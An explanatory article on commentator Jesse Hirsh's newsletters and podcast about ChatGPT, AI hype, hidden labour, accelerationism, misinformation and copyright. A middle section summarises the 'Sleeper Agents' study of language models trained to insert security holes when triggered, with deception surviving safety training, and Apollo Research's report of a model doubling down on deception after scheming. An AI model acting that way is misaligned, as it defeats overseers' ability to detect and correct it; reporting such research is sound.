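# Jesse Hirsh on ChatGPT and generative AI

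## Who is Jesse Hirsh, and how did he first respond to ChatGPT?

Jesse Hirsh is a Canadian broadcaster, public speaker and newsletter writer who comments on technology and power. For years he explained new technology on the CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, both on radio and in a weekly spot on its television news channel. He now farms in rural Eastern Ontario, and since 2023 much of his writing has been about generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound, video or code from patterns learned in large collections of examples.

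Hirsh's company, Metaviews Media Management, does research and consulting on media business models, data and social media, according to *Jesse Hirsh*, a speaker biography from CPA Canada, the national accountants' association. He also co-founded the Academy of the Impossible, which began as a centre for peer-to-peer learning and is now a farm. On his website, Hirsh uses the academy's name for the land he works, which has fibre-optic internet and is also a base for research on agriculture, media and technology. In mid-career he took a master's degree at Ryerson University on algorithms and predictive analytics. He had probably finished it before ChatGPT existed, because the university dropped the name Ryerson, used in the CPA Canada biography, in 2022.

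The same biography says he was educated at the University of Toronto's McLuhan Program, a media studies centre named after the theorist Marshall McLuhan. Speakers usually supply such biographies themselves, so this is probably Hirsh's own account rather than independent confirmation. In 1995 police arrested Hirsh, then 20, for "unauthorised" use of a computer, an offence that carried up to ten years in prison. Times Higher Education's *Terminal anarchist subjected to strip-search* (1995) reports that he had been sending out an anarchist newsletter, *The Anarchives*, from University of Toronto email accounts that belonged to his stepbrother and a friend. Both had agreed to this, but only the university could grant access. When a professor asked about the newsletter, the friend panicked and denied knowing Hirsh, so the professor concluded that a hacker had broken in, and police watched the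 account for two months. They dropped the charges once she admitted giving him permission, and had him pay the university C$400 for computer time. The story does not call Hirsh a student, and a student would presumably have had his own account, so he may have attended the McLuhan Program informally or at another time.

The case depended on who had the authority to let someone in. The stated subject of his newsletter is now authority, the recognised power to decide or be believed.

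### What ChatGPT is

ChatGPT is a program that takes a typed question or task and returns a reply that reads as if a person had written it. The American company OpenAI released it in November 2022. *Pull Quotes*, the *Review of Journalism*'s Canadian podcast on the news business, identifies the system behind that first version as GPT-3. GPT-3 is a large language model, a system trained to predict the next piece of text and then adjusted to answer questions and follow instructions.

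*Expert*, a McGill University notice for journalists, says the training starts from billions of examples of text from across the internet. For each passage, the model assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. An automatic procedure compares these probabilities with the real text and adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that the right fragment would have scored slightly higher. After many repetitions, the model predicts well. In a second stage, people write sample answers and rank the model's attempts, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely.

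The model answers a question by running the same prediction in a loop. It calculates probabilities for possible first fragments of a reply, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text until it reaches a signal to stop. After "The capital of Canada is", the word "Ottawa" scores very high because so much writing continues that way. "Toronto" scores lower, but above zero. Nothing in the loop checks the result against the world, so early ChatGPT could write fluent sentences that were wrong. Later versions can also search the web and run programs, which helps, but they still use the same loop.

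### Where his commentary appears

Hirsh's written commentary on ChatGPT and generative AI is in two newsletters. Metaviews Media Management publishes the older one, the *Eco Punks Gazette*, which grew out of a daily newsletter that ran from 2019 to 2022. The Gazette was a group effort, with discussion evenings called salons, a podcast and a Signal chat group. Its online archive lists Hirsh as the author of most issues, but the opinions in it are not necessarily his alone. The writers generally call themselves "we", the early issues give contact addresses for both Jesse and a colleague named Jan, and Jeanette Herrle and Sherida Ryan share the credit for some later issues.

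AI took up more and more of the Gazette. *AI*, an index by Hirsh, Herrle and Ryan of Gazette issues on the subject, lists twelve of the twenty issues published between 16 January and 1 August 2024. One of them is a "Winter 2024 AI Report" by Hirsh and Herrle. The Gazette came out about weekly in autumn 2023 and sometimes twice a week that winter, but it had begun to slow by August 2024 and fell to roughly one issue a month. Hirsh published issue 48, the last in its archive, on 15 January 2025.

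The second newsletter, *Metaviews: Future of Authority*, runs on Substack and had started by 27 October 2024. On that date, the Eco Punks Gazette's *Issue 45* announced the revival of the old daily, this time "with the lens of authority". A short piece in the same issue discussed the temptation to leave decisions to algorithms and advised people to know when to depart from the script.

Metaviews' welcome post, *Contemplating the Future of Authority*, gives the clearest account of the newsletter's purpose. It lists eight themes, including surveillance, the decline of expertise and whether popularity on social media now counts as authority. The first theme is whether machines can hold authority at all, given that AI already plays a part in legal rulings and hiring, and the post leaves that question open. Metaviews' *263*, a later and blunter statement of purpose from around the end of 2025,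 describes the newsletter as "an art project as much as it is analysis", treats literacy about media, politics and technology as a means of survival, and invites readers to correct anything in it.

Issue 263 also rejects forecasting, which is slightly odd for the newsletter of a self-described futurist. It describes the project as "paying attention to what is already underway". Hirsh seems to mean this. In Metaviews to the Future's *68* (2025), a June episode of his interview podcast, his guest Ted Whetstone called drones the future of warfare. Hirsh objected that they were its present, and added that people project the present into the future because the future is so uncertain. Many of his claims about AI describe the present, so the fair test is whether they were accurate when he made them. Some are still predictions, despite the newsletter's policy, and can turn out wrong.

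Hirsh's newsletter had reached issue 135 by March 2025, and he published twelve issues between 16 June and 4 July that year, ending with number 213. The pace then dropped to about two a week. Issue 302, "Howl at AI", is dated 23 April 2026 in *Hacking*, one of the newsletter's topic sections. The issues published at the faster rate are notes on the day's news, and it would be unreasonable to expect a worked-out position in each one.

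The podcast, *Metaviews to the Future*, was running by January 2025. Hirsh usually opens by asking a guest for news and then for a view of the future. Some episodes come out of his speaking work, such as Metaviews to the Future's *72* (2025), which touches on AI and automation and is based on a keynote about Ontario's food system. Speaking, which he has done for about three decades, is the steadiest part of his career. He tends to explain technology in his audience's terms. Farm Credit Canada's *How digitization is changing the face of farming* reports a talk on farm data in which he told farmers to think of data as a cash crop and to build a "digital barn" to store it in.

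### The first year after ChatGPT

Hirsh's first response to ChatGPT is hard to establish, because no broadcast, talk or post of his about it from November 2022 to the autumn of 2023 has come to light. His daily newsletter had stopped in 2022 and the Gazette began only around September 2023, so the months when many others were publishing their first opinions fell between the two. He was still working as a speaker, and TLOMA's *Jesse Hirsh* lists him for a 2023 conference of law-office managers.

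A better clue to what Hirsh thought before ChatGPT is the outline of his talk "Understanding AI and Automation: No Hype, Only Substance". It appears on *Book Jesse Hirsh, Agriculture Speaker*, a page from Talent Bureau, one of the agencies that book him. According to the outline, the "AI hype machine" is breaking down, and AI is failing to deliver much of what its promoters said it would. The talk covers what AI can and cannot do, and why people need to manage bias and risk even if they only encounter AI through search engines and social media. The outline is undated, but it most likely predates ChatGPT, because it doesn't mention chatbots or generative AI and other outlines on the page describe the pandemic as ongoing.

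If it does, the opening was badly timed, because Microsoft invested US$10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023 and the hype grew considerably. The rest of the outline has held up better. It acknowledges that AI "can and will" still do much to transform society, and its advice about bias and risk would apply unchanged to a chatbot. The outline suggests that Hirsh already thought AI was oversold when he encountered ChatGPT.

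*Trust* (Hirsh, Herrle and Ryan), another of the Gazette's index pages, lists an issue titled "Biden wants you to trust AI", dated 2 November 2023. A crisis at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, prompted the first full discussion three weeks later, on 23 November. The board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, most of the staff had threatened to leave, and he had returned within days.

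The Eco Punks Gazette's *Issue 11* called the OpenAI affair "a masterclass in how not to stage a board coup" and treated it as a problem of trust. It argued that people around the world are losing faith in their governments and now expect brands to change society. In the technology industry, however, the public ties a brand to its founder, and founders have repeatedly behaved badly, with Meta, Uber, FTX, Juicero, Theranos and Twitter given as examples. According to the issue, people are therefore moving their trust from institutions that have disappointed them to individuals who are likely to disappoint them too. It concluded that everyone in the affair loses, "especially in grace and reputation".

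The argument is quick and, in places, loose. The writers based their claim about falling trust in governments on one of their own salons and cited no survey. Their list groups frauds (Theranos, FTX) with a failed juice-machine company and firms such as Meta and Uber that kept their customers through years of scandal. Meta and Uber suggest that a company can lose the public's respect and keep growing. OpenAI did much the same, since people kept using ChatGPT despite any damage the affair did to the company's reputation.

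Hirsh later took a different view of founders. In the June 2025 podcast, when Whetstone presented Steve Jobs as a kind of benevolent dictator, Hirsh replied that people personalise leaders too much and should judge such systems as institutions. That seems the stronger position, and it fits the OpenAI case better because the dispute there was about whether a board could overrule a chief executive whom the staff and investors wanted to keep. Having a nicer chief executive would not have settled that dispute.

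A year after ChatGPT's release, issue 11 of the Gazette discussed who runs OpenAI and whether anyone should believe them. It didn't discuss what ChatGPT could do, whether its answers were any good, or whose work it might replace. Issue 12, a week later, addressed the technology by relaying the linguist Noam Chomsky's criticism of it.

The Eco Punks Gazette's next issue, *Issue 13* from early December, returned to ownership and honesty. It welcomed a coalition of companies supporting open-source AI, which anyone may inspect and reuse, as a counterweight to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, and noted that no Canadian organisation had joined. It also advertised a discussion of open source, including AI, with Mark Surman, the president of the Mozilla Foundation. Another item covered Aitana Lopez, an AI-made Instagram model from a Barcelona agency called The Clueless. According to the Gazette,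 the agency earned its money by selling nude pictures of her. *Issue 13* was fairly relaxed about that as fantasy, but called it manipulative that the agency did not make clear to buyers that she was made up.

### The talks to government

Hirsh was meanwhile speaking about AI to people who might have to buy it or regulate it. The Eco Punks Gazette's *Issue 12*, from about 30 November 2023 judging by its news items, reports that he spoke over Zoom to more than 400 leaders and managers at Service Canada on "AI, Innovation, and Upgrading Government". Service Canada is the federal service that handles pensions, employment insurance and other benefits. The notice includes a video clip but no summary, so what he told them can only be guessed from other sources.

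The closest thing to a script is another outline on the Talent Bureau page, "Upgrading Government". Its premise is that governments long saw the potential of digital technology but were slow to adopt it, "for a wide range of legitimate reasons", until the pandemic forced them to provide services online and manage staff who worked from home. It then covers what is working, what is not, and how a government can keep upgrading during a crisis. The outline is sympathetic to civil servants, since it treats their caution as reasonable, but it does not mention AI. For the AI half of the session, Hirsh must have written something new or drawn on "No Hype, Only Substance", which ends on what businesses and governments need to know to use the technology responsibly. The second seems more likely, though the only evidence is the shared subject.

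He had three more talks scheduled for the next two weeks. He was to speak to Baxter Pharmaceuticals about the future of health care, to Ontario's Agricultural Adaptation Council about the future of farming, and then, around mid-December, to Transport Canada, the federal transport department, about AI, cybersecurity and the hacking of autonomous vehicles.

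## What does Hirsh say language models are, and what does he think drives the hype?

The Eco Punks Gazette first described ChatGPT second-hand, in a short item on Noam Chomsky in issue 12, published in late November 2023. Chomsky is the linguist best known for arguing that people are born with the basic rules of language. According to the item, he thinks OpenAI will never achieve "sentience" or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do, and that its attempts waste resources. The item added that large language models take a great deal of cloud computing to build and run. It also quoted a passage contrasting the human mind with ChatGPT, which the passage called a "lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching".

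### Patterns and explanations

The passage comes from *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, an essay that Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) had published in the New York Times eight months earlier. They argue that a child can build a grammar from a small amount of language because an inborn system limits the languages a person can learn. ChatGPT takes in hundreds of terabytes of data and has no such limits, so on their view it would learn a language impossible for humans just as easily as a real one. Similarly, they argue that a program can learn both that the earth is flat and that it is round, and has only probabilities to choose between them.

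The argument centers on the difference between prediction and explanation. Someone who lets go of an apple can describe what happens ("the apple falls") or predict it beforehand. Explaining it means saying that the apple would not have fallen without gravity, and that any similar object would fall too. That requires a view of what could and could not happen, which Chomsky and colleagues think machine learning never forms. For a linguistic example, they say a program "may well" misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to anyone. They don't report having tried it, and current models read the sentence correctly.

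Watumull did ask ChatGPT a moral question, whether it would be right to make Mars habitable for people. ChatGPT set out both sides and said it had no perspective, which the essay compares to the excuse of following orders. This example is the weakest part of the essay's case. The essay itself says that ChatGPT's programmers had restricted what it could contribute on controversial subjects, and a refusal the company trained into it is poor evidence of what the underlying method can do.

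The Gazette's summary is also blunter than the essay. On AGI the essay says "That day may come, but its dawn is not yet breaking". Its "cannot" applies only if programs like ChatGPT continue to dominate the field, so OpenAI could in principle succeed by building something else. The essay makes no argument about sentience. It does complain about the money going to "so little a thing", so the Gazette's summary is better supported on that point. The subtitle of issue 12 has Chomsky arguing that AGI "ain't happening anytime soon", which is about right, but the item underneath changes this to "never". The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, takes his main complaint to be that such systems are a dead end in the search for AGI. The Gazette turned this claim about a method into a forecast about OpenAI.

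Later results also count against the claim about the method. In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned a gold-medal score by solving five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. The problems are new every year, and each requires a full written proof showing why something must be true or cannot be. Chomsky and his colleagues thought these programs could not supply such explanations. AI systems have gone further since, and they can also write proofs for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows.

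The essay describes human thought as creative conjecture followed by the correction of errors, and a language model working with a checker does nearly the same thing. Someone who agrees with Chomsky could reply that the model only guesses and the checker does the thinking, but it would be odd to apply the essay's description to people and not to the model and checker together.

The essay's point about data is better supported, since a child still learns to talk from far less language than any of these models. A model that learns language without an inborn grammar, but from vastly more text, doesn't show that a child could do the same. The success of language models therefore doesn't refute Chomsky's approach to language, though The Conversation reports that some linguists think it does.

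Comparing language models with the mind may be the wrong place to start. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* argues that a large model belongs with writing, print and internet search, as a way for people to use information that others have gathered, and is not primarily an intelligent agent. This fits how the Eco Punks Gazette used Latimer, a language model intended to reflect Black history and culture more accurately. In *Issue 29*, from February 2024, the Gazette asked Latimer about the Black Panther Party, found the answer "remarkably nuanced and well informed", and drew on the conversation to write a ten-point programme for the internet. Latimer's makers had worked with historically Black colleges and consulted the scholar Molefi Kete Asante, so people probably deserve much of the credit for a good answer.

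### The people behind the machine

In *Issue 36* of the Eco Punks Gazette, from April 2024, Hirsh wrote that there has always been "a lot of puppetry to AI", because companies hide how much human labour their systems need. He added that none of the AI in use would be possible without "massive low cost labour" to build and fine-tune the models.

His example was Just Walk Out, Amazon's system for shops without tills. Cameras and sensors tracked what each customer picked up, and Amazon charged them after they left. The issue quoted a press account of a May 2023 report by The Information, a technology news site. According to that report, as of mid-2022 more than 1,000 people in India were checking transactions and labelling video images to train the software. The system needed about 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales, while Amazon's target was 20 to 50. People may have checked fewer than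 70% of sales, since a difficult one might have needed several reviews.

Hirsh wrote that Amazon "just admitted as much" when it announced the end of the system. Both claims are wrong. The figures came from a news report that was already eleven months old, and Amazon was removing Just Walk Out from its large Fresh grocery shops while still selling it to other retailers. Amazon also disputed the account of the reviewers' role, saying they mainly labelled video to improve the software, did not watch shoppers live, and checked only the small minority of visits where the system could not determine with confidence what someone had taken.

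That reply is hard to square with The Information's report, quoted in the issue, which partly blamed "the reliance on backup humans" for customers waiting hours for their receipts. Labelling old video for training would not delay a receipt, so at least some of the reviewing must have been part of completing sales. Amazon's description may have been accurate by 2024 while leaving out how the system worked in 2022. Based on the evidence from 2022, "puppetry" is a fair though rude description.

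It fits ChatGPT less well than Just Walk Out, which recognised objects in video and was not a language model. Most of the human work on a language model comes before anyone types a question, when people write sample answers and rank the model's attempts. The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow wrote in *What Kind of Bubble is AI?* (2023) that companies spend billions acquiring and labelling training data for the largest models. In January 2023, *Time* reported that workers in Kenya had labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI, through a contractor, for less than US$2 an hour. AI companies have since hired doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and grade answers at professional rates, so the labour is no longer all "low cost".

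Hirsh was right that language models depend on a large and mostly invisible workforce. But the puppet comparison doesn't fit, because a puppet stops moving when the puppeteer leaves, while ChatGPT produces replies without workers in Nairobi typing them. The better complaint is about credit and pay, because people did the work that makes the answers useful, and users see no sign of them in the product.

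### The hype train

That January, Hirsh, Jeanette Herrle and Sherida Ryan had written in the Eco Punks Gazette's *Issue 22* that the "hype train" behind generative AI was showing no signs of slowing. Their only example was Bill Gates promoting GPT-5, then OpenAI's expected next model.

Famous promoters are a weak explanation for hype this large. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT had become the fastest-growing app in history and had pushed the big technology companies to release AI products sooner. That suggests much of the excitement came from people trying ChatGPT and liking it. Doctorow accepts that users liked it but thinks investors were subsidizing it, and he compares the result to a "sugar high" of temporarily satisfied users. It now looks doubtful that their satisfaction was temporary, since more than a billion people use AI. That doesn't refute his point about subsidy, because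 a popular product can still lose money.

Issue 22 went straight from Gates to "some interesting research" from Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff. In the "Sleeper Agents" study, Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained language models to deceive. The models behaved well in ordinary use, but when a particular trigger appeared in their instructions, they did something harmful, such as putting a security hole into otherwise safe computer code.

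The researchers then tried to train the bad behaviour out. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, they used examples of good answers, human ratings and adversarial training, in which developers provoke a model into misbehaving and then correct it. The hidden behaviour could survive all three. In some cases adversarial training taught a model to recognise its trigger better, so it looked safe in testing but still misbehaved when the real trigger came.

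The Gazette fairly described the set-up, explaining the trigger phrases and the malicious code, and sensibly noted that this matters because so many people use language models to write software. But issue 22 left out the main result, that standard safety training could fail to undo the deception. It did report that researchers could make a model deceive, which is not very surprising. The item's heading, "Adversarial Training To Create Deceptive AI", also has the method backwards, since adversarial training was one of the ways researchers tried to remove the deception.

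A passage that reads like a quotation from a news story also overstates the study's findings, calling models "exceptionally good" at deception, and "terrifyingly" so. The study showed that deception persists once somebody has put it into a model, not that models become deceptive by themselves.

Later work by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, bears on that second question. Apollo examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which nobody had deliberately trained to deceive, and found that after scheming, the model sometimes "doubles down on its deception" when a tester asks about it. The survey treats this as another sign of persistence. That inference seems weak, because repeating a lie within a conversation is much easier than keeping a habit through retraining. The finding is more important as evidence that deception can appear without anyone training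 it in, and on that point the alarm in issue 22 looks less excessive than it did in 2024.

### Effective accelerationism

Hirsh gave his fullest explanation of who is pushing AI forward, and why, in the Eco Punks Gazette's *Issue 30* in February 2024. The Gazette's index credits the issue to him alone. It was a response to Mark Surman of the Mozilla Foundation, who had challenged the Gazette's circle to find an alternative to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants people to develop technology, especially AI, as fast as possible.

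It defines the accelerationist movement as "All gas, no brakes". It says accelerationists will accept whatever it takes to get unrestricted technological progress, and believe the rise of AI must happen whatever it does to people or society. Hirsh calls this technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course and society has to adapt. He would like to dismiss it as a fantasy of young men with too much time, but he thinks it has become an ideology for "old men with too much power and money".

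The issue leaves unclear whether "must" means that nobody can stop AI or that people ought to build it quickly. If it means the first, the charge of determinism is fair, though it is then hard to see why the movement needs to campaign. If it means the second, it is a moral claim, and the charge doesn't apply.

Accelerationism's founding notes, which two pseudonymous writers published online in 2022, mostly present growing intelligence as something the laws of physics favour. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the moral argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He argues that technology is the main source of growth and of better lives, and that AI could prevent a great many deaths from causes such as disease and car crashes, so slowing it down kills people. Accelerationists also warn that strict regulation would leave AI in the hands of governments and a few large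 companies.

Hirsh's charge about wealth doesn't answer these arguments, since Andreessen could be right about medicine despite being rich, but it helps explain the hype. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, so he has money at stake when he tells the public that AI will save lives. The accelerationists' warning about concentration is also awkward for the Gazette, which had welcomed open-source AI as a counterweight to the largest companies. The two sides are closer on concentration than issue 30 suggests, and they disagree much more about whether anyone should be able to say no to AI.

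The issue lists seven groups that it says accelerationists see as their enemies:

- sceptics and critics of technology
- traditional environmentalists
- the slow movement, which includes slow food and slow living
- supporters of decentralisation and local government
- radical political economists, such as Marxists and anarchists
- conservatives and traditionalists
- people with alternative visions of the future

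Hirsh observes that most of these groups don't know they are opposing e/acc or have anything in common. The last category could include almost anyone, and the issue includes no quotes from accelerationists to show that the list is theirs. Still, much of the list is plausible. In his manifesto, Andreessen lists enemies, which he says are ideas and not people, including sustainability and the precautionary principle.

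It also includes existential risk, the idea that AI or some other technology could destroy humanity. The list doesn't name people who worry about AI safety, a real gap because they were probably the accelerationists' best-known opponents at the time. *Nathan Labenz on recent AI breakthroughs and navigating the growing rift*, an interview from the same winter, is about the split between those two camps. Labenz doesn't fit neatly into either. He makes a point of championing single-purpose systems such as self-driving cars, which he says aren't going to get out of control, but he worries about other kinds of technology. Issue 30 gives little space to people who want to speed up one sort of AI and slow down another. After the list, it turns mostly to two invented resistance movements.

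Wealth can't fully explain the hype either. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* traces the grand hopes for AI to myths at least twenty years older than language models. The models began as a technical improvement in machine translation, and within a few years people were calling them the road to AGI. On this account, people applied an existing story to a technology that seemed to fit it. Investors could then sell a future that many engineers already believed in.

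By January 2026, Hirsh expected the excitement to fade. "When the AI Bubble Bursts" (Metaviews *261*, 2026) described the coming year as a transition more than a collapse, in which "hype thins and spectacle fades" and people start asking who controls AI and who benefits. These are good questions, and they would matter just as much if the excitement lasted.

The same issue contains his shortest statement of what AI is. Hirsh points to border enforcement and predictive policing, as well as climate modelling, and argues that AI serves the aims of whoever uses it: "Power, not code, determines its direction." This is a better account than the one the Gazette borrowed from Chomsky, because it doesn't depend on the models staying weak. But it assumes that the people in charge of a model can make it do what they want. "Sleeper Agents" reports that researchers with full control of their models still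 could not reliably train hidden behaviour out of them.

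## What does he expect generative AI to do to news, copyright and culture?

Hirsh's account of misinformation also starts with power and says little about fake pictures. In issue 45 of the Eco Punks Gazette, in October 2024, he named the algorithms behind search engines and social media feeds as one of two causes. He thinks their effect on language matters more than the data platforms collect, which is what people usually discuss, because each result or recommendation determines which words a person sees. He compared this to keeping a pet, where the data is only the food and the shared language gives the relationship its meaning. In his view, this is why conspiracy theories keep succeeding and are so hard to counter.

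The other cause is secrecy. He wrote that in a crisis, people who feel cut off from decisions and suspect that those in power are acting in secret fill the gaps with "mistrust and misinformation". His remedy is "active participation and open communication".

Both causes concern the conditions under which people read the news, whether or not a particular story is fake. That fits how his company, Metaviews, describes its work. Its about page defines media as "the set of conditions that shape perception, agency, and possibility". The idea draws heavily on McLuhan, who thought a medium affects people more than its content does.

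The contrast between data and language is weaker than it sounds. A feed picks the posts it predicts a user will click on or share, based on what that user and millions of others did before. That data is why one person sees a rumour and a neighbour doesn't. Language also doesn't explain why a false theory would beat a true report, since both consist of words.

Conversation can also undo some of the damage. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, about 2,200 Americans argued with GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. They hadn't gained a say in any decision, so participation can't be the only antidote.

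### Closed doors and fake pictures

Hirsh's point about secrecy holds up better. In July 2024 a 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, England. Police at first withheld his name because of his age. Within hours, people online had filled the gap Hirsh describes with a false name and the claim that he was a Muslim asylum seeker. Riots followed. Openness probably has to come early to do much good. A judge let the press name the attacker on 1 August, but three days later rioters still attacked a hotel housing asylum seekers in Rotherham.

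The false name didn't require AI, but AI-generated images added to the trouble. In *The X factor*, Buarque (2026) analysed posts from two accounts on X and found that they included AI-generated images promoting anti-Muslim conspiracy theories. Two accounts are a small sample, though she also links the spread to X's algorithms, the first cause Hirsh gives.

The war in Iran in 2026 is a harder test, because synthetic media had become much better by then. Sikora, Ayad and Bodnar (2026), in *Iran takes new approach to war propaganda*, report that two pro-Iran networks drew more than a billion views on X in the first month, and that the regime made full use of AI, but view counts don't measure whether anyone changed their mind. EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, found that a lot of the false material was real footage, old or unrelated, with a misleading caption. Genuine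 pictures were scarce because military censorship had limited what independent journalists could report. Hirsh wrote something similar about closed doors.

Issue 45 doesn't cover chatbots as a source of news, though they may be the bigger change. Many X users now ask Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to check claims. According to EDMO, Grok has consistently spread disinformation by confirming false claims and dismissing accurate ones. Hirsh's theory about language fits chatbots better than feeds, because chatbots write the words instead of only selecting them.

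Some synthetic media does harm without deceiving anyone. The University of Cape Town's *Harmscapes* reports that Grok users created and shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women and children, without consent, in nine days. Even if viewers know such a picture is fake, the woman in it is no better off. More open government wouldn't help her much, but a law against making the picture might.

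Hirsh's company has since made larger claims about AI and public life. Its website publishes *Pressure Systems*, an unsigned news digest with a short summary at the top. On 11 June, Metaviews (2026) blamed Musk's posts and Grok for "converting algorithmic engagement into street violence and privacy litigation" in Belfast and Canada. According to the headlines on the page, the complaint about Grok's deepfakes was in Canada and the riots were in Belfast, and no headline connects the two. The page offers no evidence that Grok stirred people up, though Musk's posts may well have.

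An edition from the previous month, Metaviews' *Algorithmic Knowledge and Epistemic FUD* (2026), has better support. (FUD stands for fear, uncertainty and doubt.) It blames AI for "systemic confabulations that destabilize policy and public discourse", where a confabulation is something a model makes up and presents as fact. One of its seventeen items is a Rest of World article about five occasions when AI fabrications embarrassed governments, including one that led South Africa to withdraw a policy. Embarrassing a government is less serious than destabilising policy, and the withdrawal suggests that someone was still checking for errors.

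Two other items on the list complicate the summary. In a study in *Science*, AI outdid doctors at diagnosing emergency patients from a Boston hospital's written notes, so the shift of authority from experts to AI may sometimes be justified. The news company Semafor used an AI tool to help reduce a five-day conference with hundreds of speakers to nine takeaways. This is probably closer to AI's everyday effect on journalism, because software influences which points readers see even when nothing is made up.

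### Copyright and the commons

Hirsh favours making platforms easier to leave. In Metaviews' *26* (2025), a January podcast episode, Cory Doctorow argued that people stay on Facebook because their friends are there. He wants services to exchange messages, so that someone who moves to a rival can still talk to the people left behind. Hirsh agreed that no single service should win and said, "we want there to be a diverse ecosystem". Doctorow said this is obstructed by intellectual property laws, including rules against breaking digital locks, which Canada adopted in return for tariff-free access to the American market. Donald Trump was about to impose tariffs anyway, so Doctorow proposed that Canada drop the rules and sell the world add-ons for American products. Hirsh asked whether Canada could do the same with Chinese technology.

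That conversation was about devices and software, and it doesn't show whether Hirsh thinks an AI company should pay an author. Issue 22 of the Eco Punks Gazette, from a year earlier, comes closer to the question in its summary of a panel on AI and the commons, though the points are the panel's and not Hirsh's alone. The panellists thought AI could help people make better use of shared digital resources, or could worsen a "digital Tragedy of the Commons". They also thought it might disrupt copyright and turn the digital commons into "a space of shared, open-source creativity", and they wondered what role would remain for professional writers.

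In the usual version of the tragedy, each herder gains by adding another cow to a shared pasture, until the grass is gone. Copying a web page leaves the original intact, but it uses up server capacity, and the people who write for free can stop. The panel's fear was sound, because there is evidence of both problems. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth used to download its images and video had grown by half since January 2024, largely because of programs collecting data for AI. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) studied Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions for free. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity there fell by about a quarter compared with similar sites whose users had little access to ChatGPT.

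That hope has some support in law. In March 2025 a US appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that copyright requires a human author, so in the United States anyone may reuse a picture that a machine made on its own. But open-source creativity also depends on copyright. Some free software licences require people who distribute improved versions to share their improvements, and authors can sue those who don't because they own the copyright. Without copyright, a company could build on the commons and distribute the result without sharing its improvements.

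Within four days in the summer of 2025, Hirsh published issues titled "Authority Without Archives", "The Myth of the Echo Chamber" and "Can AI Kill Copyright?". Others were asking the last question too. Techdirt's *AI Is Making Many People Rethink Copyright* (2025) argues that attempts to stop the growth of copyright had always failed because nobody had the political influence to oppose the industry's lobbyists, and that excitement about AI has changed this. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya goes further, predicting that copyright may soon be unenforceable. He thinks artists could earn a living in other ways, such as live performance. Carvão (2025), in *Copyright Is Dead. But Is It?*, calls this a convenient position for someone who invests in businesses that need huge amounts of data.

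It also doesn't help most authors, who can't fill a concert hall. Currier (2025) quotes one such author, the Australian journalist Tracey Spicer, whose latest book is about AI discriminating against marginalised people. She argued in the Guardian that weakening Australia's copyright law would sacrifice writers' livelihoods to "brogrammers", and that books hold the stories a society tells about itself. Her argument about livelihoods seems the stronger of the two, because a story can survive even if its author isn't paid, but fewer people could then afford to write new ones.

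So far, American courts have kept copyright in force and put a monetary value on it. Dorrell, in *The AI copyright question has no easy answers*, counted more than 50 cases brought by creators against technology firms. Most depend on fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission, depending partly on its purpose and on the harm to the market for the original. Rozenshtein and Samuelson (2025), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss the two best-known rulings, both from June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge found that training a model on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had brought too little evidence of harm to their sales, but warned that copying books to train models without permission would often be illegal.

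Anthropic settled the piracy claims for US$1.5 billion, and a judge gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025. It comes to about US$3,000 a book before legal fees, and many authors have to split that with a publisher. In February 2025, a federal court in Delaware had rejected the fair use defence of another AI company, ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a rival's case summaries. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so it is still an open question whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is fair use.

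Copyright can also threaten the commons. In October 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the Authors Guild's claim that ChatGPT's summaries of novels infringe copyright. The law professor Matthew Sag asked whether "copyright winter" was coming to Wikipedia, which is full of plot summaries. Sag also doubts that licensing can solve the problem of training data. OpenAI announced a partnership with Disney in December 2025, but no company can negotiate with everyone who has written a web page. Large settlements and licences would suit companies that can afford them, which conflicts with the Gazette's earlier hope that open-source AI would be a counterweight to those companies.

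### Latimer and the missing word

The Eco Punks Gazette's test of Latimer, presented in issue 29 as "A Pro Black LLM", concerned whose culture a model learns from. The model is named after Lewis Latimer, a Black inventor, and its makers wanted to correct what the Gazette called a "bias toward a white culture default". The writers praised its answer about the Black Panther Party but reported no comparison with ChatGPT. The Panthers are also among the best-documented groups in Black American history, so the test can't show that Latimer was any better.

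The ten-point programme that followed tracks the Panthers' 1966 programme nearly point by point, with the internet in place of the neighbourhood. The Panthers wanted power to determine the destiny of "our Black Community", and the Gazette demands it for "our online communities and digital identities". Some of the demands translate well, such as the call for schools to teach marginalised people's history accurately. But the demand to free Black prisoners becomes one on behalf of people "imprisoned in the digital realm", which is hard to make sense of. The word "Black" appears in none of the ten points, even though the writers had used a model designed to stop the erasure of Black culture.

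They wrote only that "we came up with" the list after talking to Latimer, so it isn't clear how much of the wording was the model's.

### The secret society

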